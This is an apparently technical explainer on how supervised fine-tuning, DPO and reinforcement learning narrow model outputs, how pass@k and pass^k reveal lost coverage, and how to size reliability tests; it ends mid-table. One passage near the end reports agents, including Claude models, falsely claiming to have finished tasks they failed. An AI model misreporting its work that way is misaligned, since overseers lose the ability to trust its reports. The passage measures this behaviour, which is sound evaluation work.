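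On the same task, SFT lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35 in models from another open pipeline, built by the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. DPO and PPO each then lowered it to 2.17. The small drop from 2.35 to 2.17 compounds over a whole answer, dividing the effective number of 200-token answers by about 8 million. SFT had already divided that number by about 10^47.

Iterative DPO, which collects new pairs from the updated model, kept more variety than ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh samples expose the model to answers that a fixed dataset would miss. But PPO also trains on the current model's answers, and it reduced variety as much as ordinary DPO did, so fresh samples can't be the only reason.

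A quite different measure gives a similar result for OLMo-2 7B. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) give a separate base model several answers to the same prompt and measure how improbable the last one is under that model, given the earlier ones. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. The score is also reduced for incoherent text, so that random noise doesn't count as variety. On 150 general requests, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total fall.

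### Two training lines in Olmo 3

The most detailed comparison uses Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distance between pairs of answers.

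Olmo 3 has two main lines, Think and Instruct. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks (RLVR), but on different data. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives changes in semantic variety as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
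| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between Think and Instruct to the models' training data. The Think line's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider set of sources. The two lines ended with similar variety, so the data seem to affect when variety is lost more than how much is lost overall.

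Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, which complicates the comparison in the table. That Think model had 38% of the base model's variety, and a second round of SFT on broader data raised this to 62%. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT. Instruct's examples also left out the reasoning and added function calls, and its DPO pairs were different. No experiment changed only the number of teachers.

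To test whether writing out the reasoning makes Think's final answers alike, the researchers made the models skip it. They report that variety did not recover, and their figures support this for most tasks, but they do not discuss an exception in summarisation. On one set of Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning raised the final Think model's variety from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, beating human-written ones in 12.5% of comparisons instead of 38.2%, so the regained variety may have come largely from mistakes.

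Reinforcement learning can leave most of the variety in place, as it did in RL-Zero. But RL-Zero also changed the model much less than Think's training did. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero versions got 50% to 61% of single answers right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

These results qualify the usual description of SFT as broad and preference training as narrow. SFT leaves a model about as broad as the examples it is trained on, but the base model learned from a far wider range of text. Given a question about ibuprofen, a base model might continue with a forum argument, a list of similar questions or the rest of a leaflet. SFT makes nearly all such continuations unlikely before preference training begins. How much variety DPO can then remove depends on how much is left. It removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in the Think line and more than a third in the Instruct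 line.

An SFT model's answers can therefore vary much less than its base model's and still be unreliable. For example, it may always respond to a question about ibuprofen with a short, polite paragraph of advice, but get the advice wrong four times in ten.

### Errors removed and variety lost

Some of the lost variety is harmless, because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measure variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If the correct answers are as varied as before, the whole reduction comes from removing errors.

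The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The share in the fourth column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers. The last column shows the share stated in the paper's text.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share lost among correct answers | Share stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
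| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two columns roughly agree except on MBPP, where the stated 38% matches the share that comes from removed errors, so the text may have swapped the two figures. The Think model's results on MBPP also imply about 65%.

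On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was in programs that didn't work. This comparison rests on few problems, because by the paper's pass@16 figures the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 tries. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as a word limit, most of the loss was among answers that were already acceptable. In mathematics the correct answers all end in the same number, so what disappeared was variety in how the solutions were worded or worked out. Few users would miss it. (Whether the model also lost the ability to solve some hard problems is a separate question.)

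Less variety doesn't always come with more correct answers. In the Instruct line, the algebra problems went like this:

| After | Variety among all answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.132 | 56% |
| DPO | 0.071 | 51% |
| RLVR | 0.057 | 71% |

DPO nearly halved the variety of answers while accuracy fell by five points. RLVR then raised accuracy by 20 points and removed little variety. The pattern was much the same on the geometry problems.

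Karouzos and colleagues also argue that variety among correct answers determines how much a model gains from majority voting. Their best evidence compares two models that each got about 49% of the algebra problems right. Voting over 16 samples added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model without its reasoning, whose correct answers were half as varied. But voting counts only final answers, not the wording of the solutions. The larger gain more likely means that RL-Zero had more problems where the right answer was the most common but did not appear in every sample. Varied solutions may occur alongside that pattern without causing it.

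### Open-ended writing

Stories have no correct answer, so the same separation is impossible, and people may have wanted the variety that was lost. Karouzos and colleagues had the Olmo 3 models write 16 stories for each of 500 prompts. They estimated the number of distinct stories with the Vendi score, which is 1 if all 16 are identical and 16 if they are completely unrelated. They used GPT-4.1 mini to compare single stories with the base model's.

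| Model | Effective number of distinct stories | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | – |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Think after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, trained on mathematics | 7.0 | 49.9% |

Most of the gain in quality and most of the loss of variety came with SFT. The judge received one story from each model at a time, so its verdicts could not reflect how similar the 16 stories were. A tuned model is clearly better for someone who asks for one story, but it may not be better for a teacher whose thirty pupils all ask for a story from the same prompt.

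Tuning probably removed less variety than the base model's 6.9 suggests, because some of the base model's outputs may have been rambling or barely stories. The tuned models' stories became more alike in general content, as measured by the sentence vectors, but their wording became more varied and their details still contradicted one another.

Fortier and colleagues found the same early convergence in August 2026. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After SFT, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, on a scale where 1 means identical, and many answers read like paraphrases of one another. DPO and RLVR increased the similarity only modestly. The requests with the most similar answers after SFT were almost the same ones as at the end of training. The requests came from a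 set already known to produce similar answers, so this level of similarity isn't typical of all open-ended requests.

The 23% that DPO removed in Olmo 3's Instruct line is an average over very different tasks, which explains its apparent conflict with this result. DPO removed 53% of the base model's variety on one set of news summaries and 42% on the algebra problems, but only 9% on stories and 2% on a set of real users' requests. In both studies, SFT caused most of the narrowing on open-ended tasks.

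Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to take SFT examples from more teachers, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied examples would help much, because they trace the sameness to pretraining. Fortier's team fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 1,000 examples, including one new metaphor for each of five topics. When the new metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. When the metaphor used food, the model did not adopt it. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still called time a river in 48% of its answers.

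Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a model's most likely answers but not introduce new ones. Their follow-up weakens this conclusion, because the model learned the unlikely metaphor for time after five to seven copies. SFT can therefore introduce new ideas, but they need more repetition than familiar ones.

The Olmo 3 figures suggest that how much lost variety later training can restore depends on the task. Training on Instruct's broader examples after Think's narrow ones restored 89% of the lost variety on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but only 12% on stories. Changing the prompt may be an easier way to get different stories. When Fortier and colleagues put nature-themed metaphors in the prompt, the base model's imagery shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. A developer could include different examples with each request, although tuned models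 may respond to them less than the base model did.

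## Checking whether training added ability and what it cost

Preference training and reinforcement learning can raise the share of good answers either by making occasional good answers more frequent or by enabling the model to produce good answers it almost never gave before. To tell which has happened, a developer can sample many answers to each prompt from the model before and after training and plot pass@k for both.

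Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its tries at 70 tasks out of 100 and never succeeds at the other 30. The table shows three models that training might produce from it.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Succeeds half the time on the same 70 tasks | 35% | 70% | 70% |
| Always solves 50 of those tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
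| Succeeds half the time on 90 tasks | 45% | 90% | 90% |

If the gain fades as k grows, training has probably sharpened the model, moving probability onto answers it could already give. If the old model overtakes the new one, training has also reduced the range of tasks the model can solve. A gain that persists at large k suggests that training widened that range. Ranking by pass@1 would put the model that lost 20 tasks above the one that gained 20.

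### Evidence for sharpening

The sharpening view became prominent with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). According to Oh and colleagues' summary, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one try, but worse when each had many. Almost all the evidence came from mathematics and code, where base models have been trained on a lot of relevant text and a lucky final answer can count as a success.

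Oh and colleagues extended the test to agents in October 2026. They compared 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with the versions their developers had tuned for release. Each model got 128 tries at every task in three benchmarks. BFCL tests sequences of tool calls, WebShop tests whether the agent can buy a product that matches a description, and ACEBench mixes several kinds of tool use. Base models aren't trained on a format for calling tools, so the researchers gave them a simple harness, consisting of a prompt that lists the tools in plain text and a program that extracts the calls from the reply.

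Gemma-4 31B, an open model from Google, changed like this on WebShop's 500 tasks:

| Result over 128 tries | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved on some tries | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

In a smaller run with 32 tries, tuning raised pass@1 from 18.2% to 40.3%, but the base model overtook the tuned one after about three tries. Over 128 tries, the tuned model failed at 165 tasks that the base model had solved at least once, and solved only 7 that it had not. Tuning made the model dependable on a quarter of the tasks but left nearly half on which retrying was useless.

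This was the largest loss of coverage in the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The effect also depended on model size. When results were averaged over the largest model in each of the four families, the base models overtook the tuned ones after about 22 tries. The smallest base models never caught up within 128 tries, mainly because tuning had taught models of that size basic skills such as writing valid tool calls.

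With a correct reward of 0 or 1, the theoretical RLHF optimum never lowers a prompt's success rate, so coverage, measured by pass@k, should not fall at any k. But real training only approximates that optimum. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all fail, and if the success rate is 1%, all eight answers in a group fail 92% of the time. Updates from other prompts may then eliminate the rare correct answers. Oh and colleagues also cite evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies wrong actions that the base model already favoured.

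The base models used the harness and the tuned models used each benchmark's standard interface, which could distort the comparison. On WebShop, this difference seems to matter little to the tuned Gemma-4 31B's coverage, since its pass@32 was 52.0% with the standard interface and 54.4% with the harness. Raising its temperature also hardly helped, although a higher temperature recovered some coverage for most of the other large models tested. The base model's result depends much more on the harness, as its pass@32 was 78.4% with it and 38.8% without it.

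### What the Sharpening Tax measures

Oh and colleagues condense the two curves into one number, the Sharpening Tax. For a budget of K tries, they first measure how much each model gains from trying again:

S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / ((K − 1)(1 − pass@1))

where the sum runs over k from 1 to K − 1. The tax is S(K) for the base model minus S(K) for the tuned one. At K = 2, S is simply the share of first-try failures that a second try would fix.

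The tax can be positive even when tuning has not reduced coverage. Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each try. A second try fixes half its failures, so its S(2) is 0.5. If the tuned model solves the same 90% of tasks on every try and never solves the rest, a second try fixes none of its failures, so its S(2) is 0 and the tax is 0.5. But tuning has raised pass@1 from 50% to 90% and pass@2 from 75% to 90%.

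With a larger budget, S also gives more weight to late successes. Among tasks that fail on the first of 128 tries, one first solved on the last try counts as 1, one solved on the second try counts as 1/127, and one never solved counts as 0. A model that solves these tasks on the second try therefore scores almost as low as one that never solves them.

At K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations, but in 12 of those 36 the tuned model solved more tasks than its base model within 128 tries. For Gemma-4 12B on BFCL, coverage rose from 47.0% to 74.0% despite a tax of 0.075. For Gemma-4 31B on WebShop, coverage fell by 32 points, but the tax was only 0.036.

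The six cases with a negative tax were three small models on BFCL, one small model on WebShop, and two Qwen3.5 models on ACEBench. Coverage rose sharply in the BFCL cases, such as from 24.0% to 61.5% for Ministral 3 3B. But Qwen3.5 4B had a slightly negative tax on ACEBench even though its coverage fell from 94.0% to 87.7%.

Direct comparisons of coverage give more mixed results than the tax does. In the next table, a change counts as clear if its reported 95% interval excludes zero.

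| Benchmark | Clear loss of coverage | Clear gain | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| WebShop | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| ACEBench | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Losses of coverage were therefore common but far from universal, and they depended on the kind of task as well as the size of the model. The tax is still a useful warning that retries have become less valuable, and it takes few tries to estimate. An estimate from 8 tries on half of the tasks predicted the ranking of the tax at 32 tries on the other half, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A developer who wants to know whether the model has lost abilities should look at which tasks it lost and gained.

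### Factual recall

Facts are a cleaner test of sharpening than mathematics, because nobody can work out an arbitrary fact by reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set, so the models could not have learned the tested facts from it.

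Accuracy still rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. The table gives results on the Natural Questions benchmark, with one greedy answer per question. Rejection fine-tuning here means repeatedly sampling answers from the current model and running SFT on the correct ones.

| Model | Before | SFT | Rejection fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 36.7% | 30.5% | 46.4% |
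| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 25.3% | 23.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 22.9% | 34.1% |

After reinforcement learning, the models often did as well in one or two tries as they had in 16 or 32 before. Given 256 tries, the original models could usually produce the same facts, so training made facts they already contained much easier to retrieve.

The researchers also took questions that the original model got wrong under greedy decoding and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples. Training fixed about 52% of the questions where it appeared 9 to 16 times, about 84% where it appeared at least 65 times, and 6% to 13% where it never appeared. Since the training contained no information about these facts, the answers in that last group were more likely already in the model, at a probability too low for 128 samples to show, than newly learned. On SimpleQA,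 a harder benchmark where the models rarely answered correctly, no method helped much.

### Evidence for wider reach

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a gain that persisted over a thousand tries. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason through SFT on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They then applied reinforcement learning, first to about 49,000 mathematics problems and then to programming problems, rewarding only correct final answers or programs that passed every test.

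On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming contest problems, average single-try accuracy rose from 34.1% to 44.1%. The researchers then drew 1,024 answers per problem from each model. The trained model stayed about 10 points ahead for every number of tries, k, up to 1,024. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this lead, because contest programs have to pass demanding tests.

In a separate comparison with 64 tries per problem, training added 23 solvable problems on this version of the benchmark and 30 on the previous one. Those counts are weaker evidence than the long curve, because the old model has a 53% chance of failing all 64 tries on a problem it solves 1% of the time.

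The standard evaluation used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. More varied sampling might have uncovered more of the SFT model's rare solutions. Even so, a steady 10-point lead over 1,024 tries is hard to explain if further training only increased the frequency of answers that the SFT model already gave fairly often.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested the sharpening account in another way, by training models with the same algorithm but two different rewards. One reward was given for correct answers. The other was the log-probability of the answer under the original model, which encourages the model to concentrate on answers it already favours and is calculated without checking whether they are correct. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two sets of competition problems.

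| Training | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@16 | HMMT 2025 pass@1 | HMMT 2025 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 45.6% | 9.4% | 21.1% |
| Correctness reward | 40.9% | 66.7% | 16.6% | 32.2% |
| Sharpening reward, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 60.0% | 13.6% | 30.0% |
| Sharpening reward, last checkpoint | 12.0% | 23.3% | 4.9% | 10.0% |

The correctness reward worked better and was stable. Pure sharpening collapsed because shorter answers have higher probabilities, so the model learned to cut its reasoning short. When Mittal and colleagues trained smaller models on answers of a fixed length, the collapse largely disappeared.

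They conclude that rewards for correct answers do more than sharpen. The results support this as a claim about training methods, but they also weaken pass@16 as evidence of new ability, because the sharpening reward, at its best checkpoint, raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 14 points without any information about which answers were right. Both gains may come partly from shorter answers. Training capped answers at 4,096 tokens, and if the tests used the same cap, a model that learned to write shorter solutions would finish more of them.

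On easier problems, the correctness reward again raised pass@1 much more than pass@16. Qwen2.5-3B's pass@1 on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, rose from 58.3% to 66.9%, while its pass@16 rose only from 87.5% to 87.9%. The model already solved most of these problems within 16 tries, so its pass@16 had little room to improve.

### The starting point decides which stage gets the credit

Comparing a base model with its finished version cannot isolate the effect of training after SFT. The tuned models in the agent study had gone through undisclosed mixtures of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, any of which could have removed coverage. The experiments on programming, factual recall and competition mathematics do isolate a later step because they started from models that had already been tuned, but only the programming experiment clearly started from a model tuned with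 SFT alone.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, varied the starting point by saving checkpoints while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. They trained these checkpoints with SFT, reinforcement learning, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning, using the same questions, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K.

Reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both. Direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% even at a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens. Some early runs failed to improve, however, and the reported figures exclude them.

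Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving few new ones for reinforcement learning to find. Their other results fit this. From the 10-billion-token checkpoint onwards, direct reinforcement learning, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning all reached about the same pass@32, so whichever stage came first produced most of the gain in coverage. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning finds solutions that SFT cannot.

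The choice of questions may also help to explain why the programming result looks so different. Chen and colleagues assembled a new set of problems and trained at length, whereas Bansal and colleagues reused the SFT questions for a small model. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but they give developers some reason to reserve questions for reinforcement learning instead of using them all for SFT.

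More varied SFT data also widened coverage. When the researchers used all the solutions in their dataset, about 23 per question instead of one, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning did less well against SFT until they added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining.

SFT lowered scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. A pass@k curve on the training subject would not show this loss, so a developer should also rerun tests of unrelated abilities.

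### What a finite number of tries can prove

No number of failures proves that a model can't produce an answer. If a model fails n times in a row, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 3/n, which is 2.3% for 128 tries and 0.3% for 1,024. "Never solved" in the agent study therefore means solved less often than about once in 43 tries. Data of this kind can't show whether training created an ability from nothing.

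For most users, that question matters little. Suppose a model writes a correct program for some request once in 500 tries, and training raises this to one in two. The old model would probably have succeeded at least once in 1,024 tries, so a researcher could call the change sharpening. But someone who wants one working program would have waited through hundreds of failures before training, and now usually gets it by the second try.

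Lost coverage matters when there is a way to recognise a success among many samples. A company with a strict proof checker and plenty of computing power might prefer the base model. Lost coverage also matters for a chatbot that gives each person one reply, because questions it used to answer well some of the time now always get bad answers, and average pass@1 may not show this.

The check is therefore most informative when it keeps the results for each prompt. A developer can tune the temperature for the SFT model and its successor separately, draw the same number of answers from each, and list the prompts that went from some successes to none or from none to some. It is worth resampling the listed prompts, because a single success may be luck. Oh and colleagues also used 32 attempts per task to choose between the base and tuned models for that task. For the largest models on WebShop, this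 raised pass@128 by 13.6 points over always using the tuned model.

### Training that keeps coverage

Raising the temperature after training can restore some variety, but it did not improve pass@1 for any of the large models Oh and colleagues tested, and sometimes lowered it. They propose changing the temperature during reinforcement learning instead. Their method, posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS), keeps a running estimate of how often the model succeeds at each prompt. It raises the temperature on prompts where the model usually fails and lowers it on those where the model usually succeeds, within a range such as 0.67 to 1.5.

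The aim is to produce more groups that contain both successes and failures, since GRPO learns only from those. For n answers with success rate p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 16 answers is 15% at p = 0.01 and 56% at p = 0.05. A modest rise in the success rate on a hard prompt therefore gives the algorithm much more to learn from. A higher temperature does not always produce that rise, but in the PPO experiments PTGS left fewer prompts with no successes.

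Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two small puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and tested it on 64 new puzzles from each. The table shows averages over five PPO runs.

| Game and training | pass@1 | pass@128 | pass^128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, before training | 20.7% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Sokoban, temperature 1.0 | 46.5% | 55.0% | 36.2% |
| Sokoban, temperature 1.5 | 57.4% | 64.4% | 52.2% |
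| Sokoban, PTGS | 61.1% | 69.7% | 49.7% |
| FrozenLake, before training | 26.3% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| FrozenLake, temperature 1.0 | 63.7% | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| FrozenLake, temperature 1.5 | 62.8% | 68.4% | 54.7% |
| FrozenLake, PTGS | 65.0% | 80.0% | 42.5% |

PTGS recovered part of the lost coverage without lowering pass@1. On Sokoban, a fixed temperature of 1.5 gave much of the same benefit. On FrozenLake, coverage rose, but the share of puzzles solved on all 128 tries fell from 50.9% to 42.5%. The uncertainty on these figures is often 10 points or more, so the fall may be noise, but it is still a reason to measure pass^k as well.

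To keep the model from narrowing too early, Chen and colleagues made only one update per batch of sampled answers. With two or four updates per batch, the model's token entropy collapsed after around 100 steps. They also found that training on the 2,200 hardest mathematics prompts raised accuracy on AIME 2024 more than training on all 49,000, to 65.9% against 63.3%. In factual recall, facts that never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. These comparisons measured accuracy, not coverage, but they are a reason to be cautious about discarding prompts on which the model nearly always fails.

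Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from SFT and reinforcement learning at every step. Among the methods that used one example solution per question, this gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint, and it preserved general abilities. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of either SFT or direct reinforcement learning, which makes it a poor choice for a system that returns a single answer.

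A more direct approach is to reward pass@k itself. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out what this does when the reward is 0 or 1 and a KL penalty keeps the model near its reference. For a prompt with success rate p, the slope of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1). The slope is large when success is rare and almost zero when it is common. At the optimum, the success rate p* satisfies

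k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β × (log-odds of p* − log-odds of the starting rate)

where the log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)). With k = 1, every prompt gets the same push. With a larger k, hard prompts get more and easy prompts less. Solving the equation for β = 0.5 gives these success rates:

| Before training | After training for pass@1 | After training for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
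| 60% | 92% | 67% |

Matrenok and colleagues show that ordinary training reaches the same optimum if β varies by prompt. In this example, β would be 0.29 for the prompt that starts at 1% and 3.4 for the one that starts at 60%. A developer can estimate the starting rates once, from samples of the reference model, and use the adjusted β values in existing methods, including DPO. In tests on mathematics and code, this approach controlled sharpening and matched a method that needs several answers for every update, while generating far fewer answers.

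The last row of the table shows how much reliability a model may lose when it is trained for pass@4 instead of pass@1. If the model answers the ibuprofen question well 60% of the time before training, training for pass@1 would give ten good replies in a row 42% of the time, and training for pass@4 only 2%. Training for pass@4 makes sense when a checker can pick out the one good answer. If each user sees a single reply, a developer should train for pass@1 and consider a larger k only for prompts that the model almost never answers well.

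## Deciding whether a model is dependable enough

How reliable a model has to be depends on how people will use it. A copywriter who asks for twenty slogans and keeps the best one needs only one good draft, so pass@20 is the right measure. A patient who asks once about ibuprofen sees one reply, so pass@1 matters more. If a system issues refunds all day with nobody checking, every refund has to be right, which is what pass^k measures.

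A chatbot that should treat millions of people equally well also needs every answer to be good, but pass^k is close to useless when k is in the millions. Even a model that fails once in a million answers has only a 37% chance of giving a million good ones. It makes more sense to estimate the number of failures by multiplying the number of answers by the failure rate, then decide how many of each kind are tolerable.

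Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it acts alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing begins, because a developer who sets them later may be tempted to pick a threshold the model has already met. It also keeps the measures separate, so that a pleasant tone cannot make up for dangerous advice.

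### How many successes a claim needs

Suppose a model answers a prompt well in twenty tries out of twenty. A model with a true success rate of p does this with probability p^20, which is 36% at p = 0.95 and 5% at p = 0.86. At 95% confidence, twenty straight successes therefore support only a rate above about 86%, and n straight successes support a rate above 0.05^(1/n).

| Claimed success rate | Tries needed with no failures | Tries needed with one failure |
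|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The developer has to fix the number of tries in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until they see 299 successes in a row will eventually see them, even from a model that isn't good enough. A good model can also fail the test. One with a true success rate of 99.5% gets through 299 tries without a failure only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is more likely to pass such a model.

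These figures apply only to what the developer sampled. If all 299 answers are to the same ibuprofen question, they support a 99% success rate for that question in that wording, whereas one answer to each of 299 randomly chosen user questions would support that rate across such questions.

Milletarì and Kundu show how the two kinds of sampling affect the precision of an average score. For M tasks with N runs each,

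variance of the average = (V + W/N) / M

where V is the variance of success rates between tasks and W is the average of p(1 − p). Suppose success rates are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Grading 400 answers then gives a standard error of 6.8 percentage points with 20 tasks run 20 times each, but 2.5 points with 400 tasks run once each. Even unlimited repeats of the 20 tasks would only reduce the 6.8 to 6.5.

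A single answer to a prompt doesn't show how consistently the model answers it, so a sensible plan is to grade one answer to each of many real prompts, then sample several answers to each prompt in a smaller set.

### Faults that appear once in a thousand answers

A fault that occurs in one answer per thousand will appear about a thousand times in a million answers, but a test of 299 answers would miss it 74% of the time.

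Random sampling soon becomes impractical for the most serious faults. Rabanser and colleagues mention that aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in a million answers, a developer would need about three million graded answers, none of them dangerous.

Testing only the riskiest questions requires far fewer answers. Suppose one reply in a thousand is dangerous, and every dangerous reply is to a question that mentions a blood thinner. If one question in fifty mentions one, the failure rate on those questions is 5%, and a developer who checks 59 answers to them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. To estimate how many users will get such a reply, the developer also has to know how common those questions are.

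An average score can hide rare but severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score highly.

### When a judge has to score the answers

Honesty and tone usually need a human or AI judge, whose own mistakes affect the count. Let b be the true share of bad answers, s the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. Then

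flagged share = b × s + (1 − b) × f

If 1% of answers are bad, a judge that flags 90% of bad answers and 3% of good ones will flag 3.9% of all answers, and about three quarters of those flags will be wrong. Even a perfect model would almost never get through 299 answers without a flag, so people need to recheck the flagged answers. Judges can also miss bad answers. If a judge catches only half of them, 299 answers without a flag support a success rate above 98%, not 99%.

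The audit in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these errors can be. A language model played the customer in the tests, and two AI judges checked 19,390 of its messages for invented or contradictory facts. The judges flagged 6.3%. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of 60 sampled flagged messages, but agreed with the judges on all 60 of the unflagged messages they read.

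If both samples are representative, about 3% of the messages were faulty and flagged. Although all 60 of the verdicts checked on unflagged messages were correct, the judges could still have missed faults in up to 5% of those messages, so the true share of faulty messages could be nearly 8%. The developer would learn more by having people read more of the unflagged messages.

Some kinds of dishonesty are easier to test because the model's claim can be checked against a fact. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compared agents' claims to have finished a task with the result of rerunning the task's grading program. On 97 professional tasks, they confirmed 17 false claims of success by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. An ordinary score would not reveal these false claims, because an agent that fails and admits it gets the same score as one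 that fails and claims success. A false claim doesn't prove that the agent knew it was false.

Tone can't be checked against a fact, so before trusting an AI judge of tone, a developer should have at least two people grade the same answers and see how often they agree with each other.

### How reliable current models are

Li and colleagues' benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, contains 507 support tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and any missing or extra change counts as a failure. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The table shows five of the 18 models, and its last three columns are numbers of tasks.

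| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once | Published pass^20 | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

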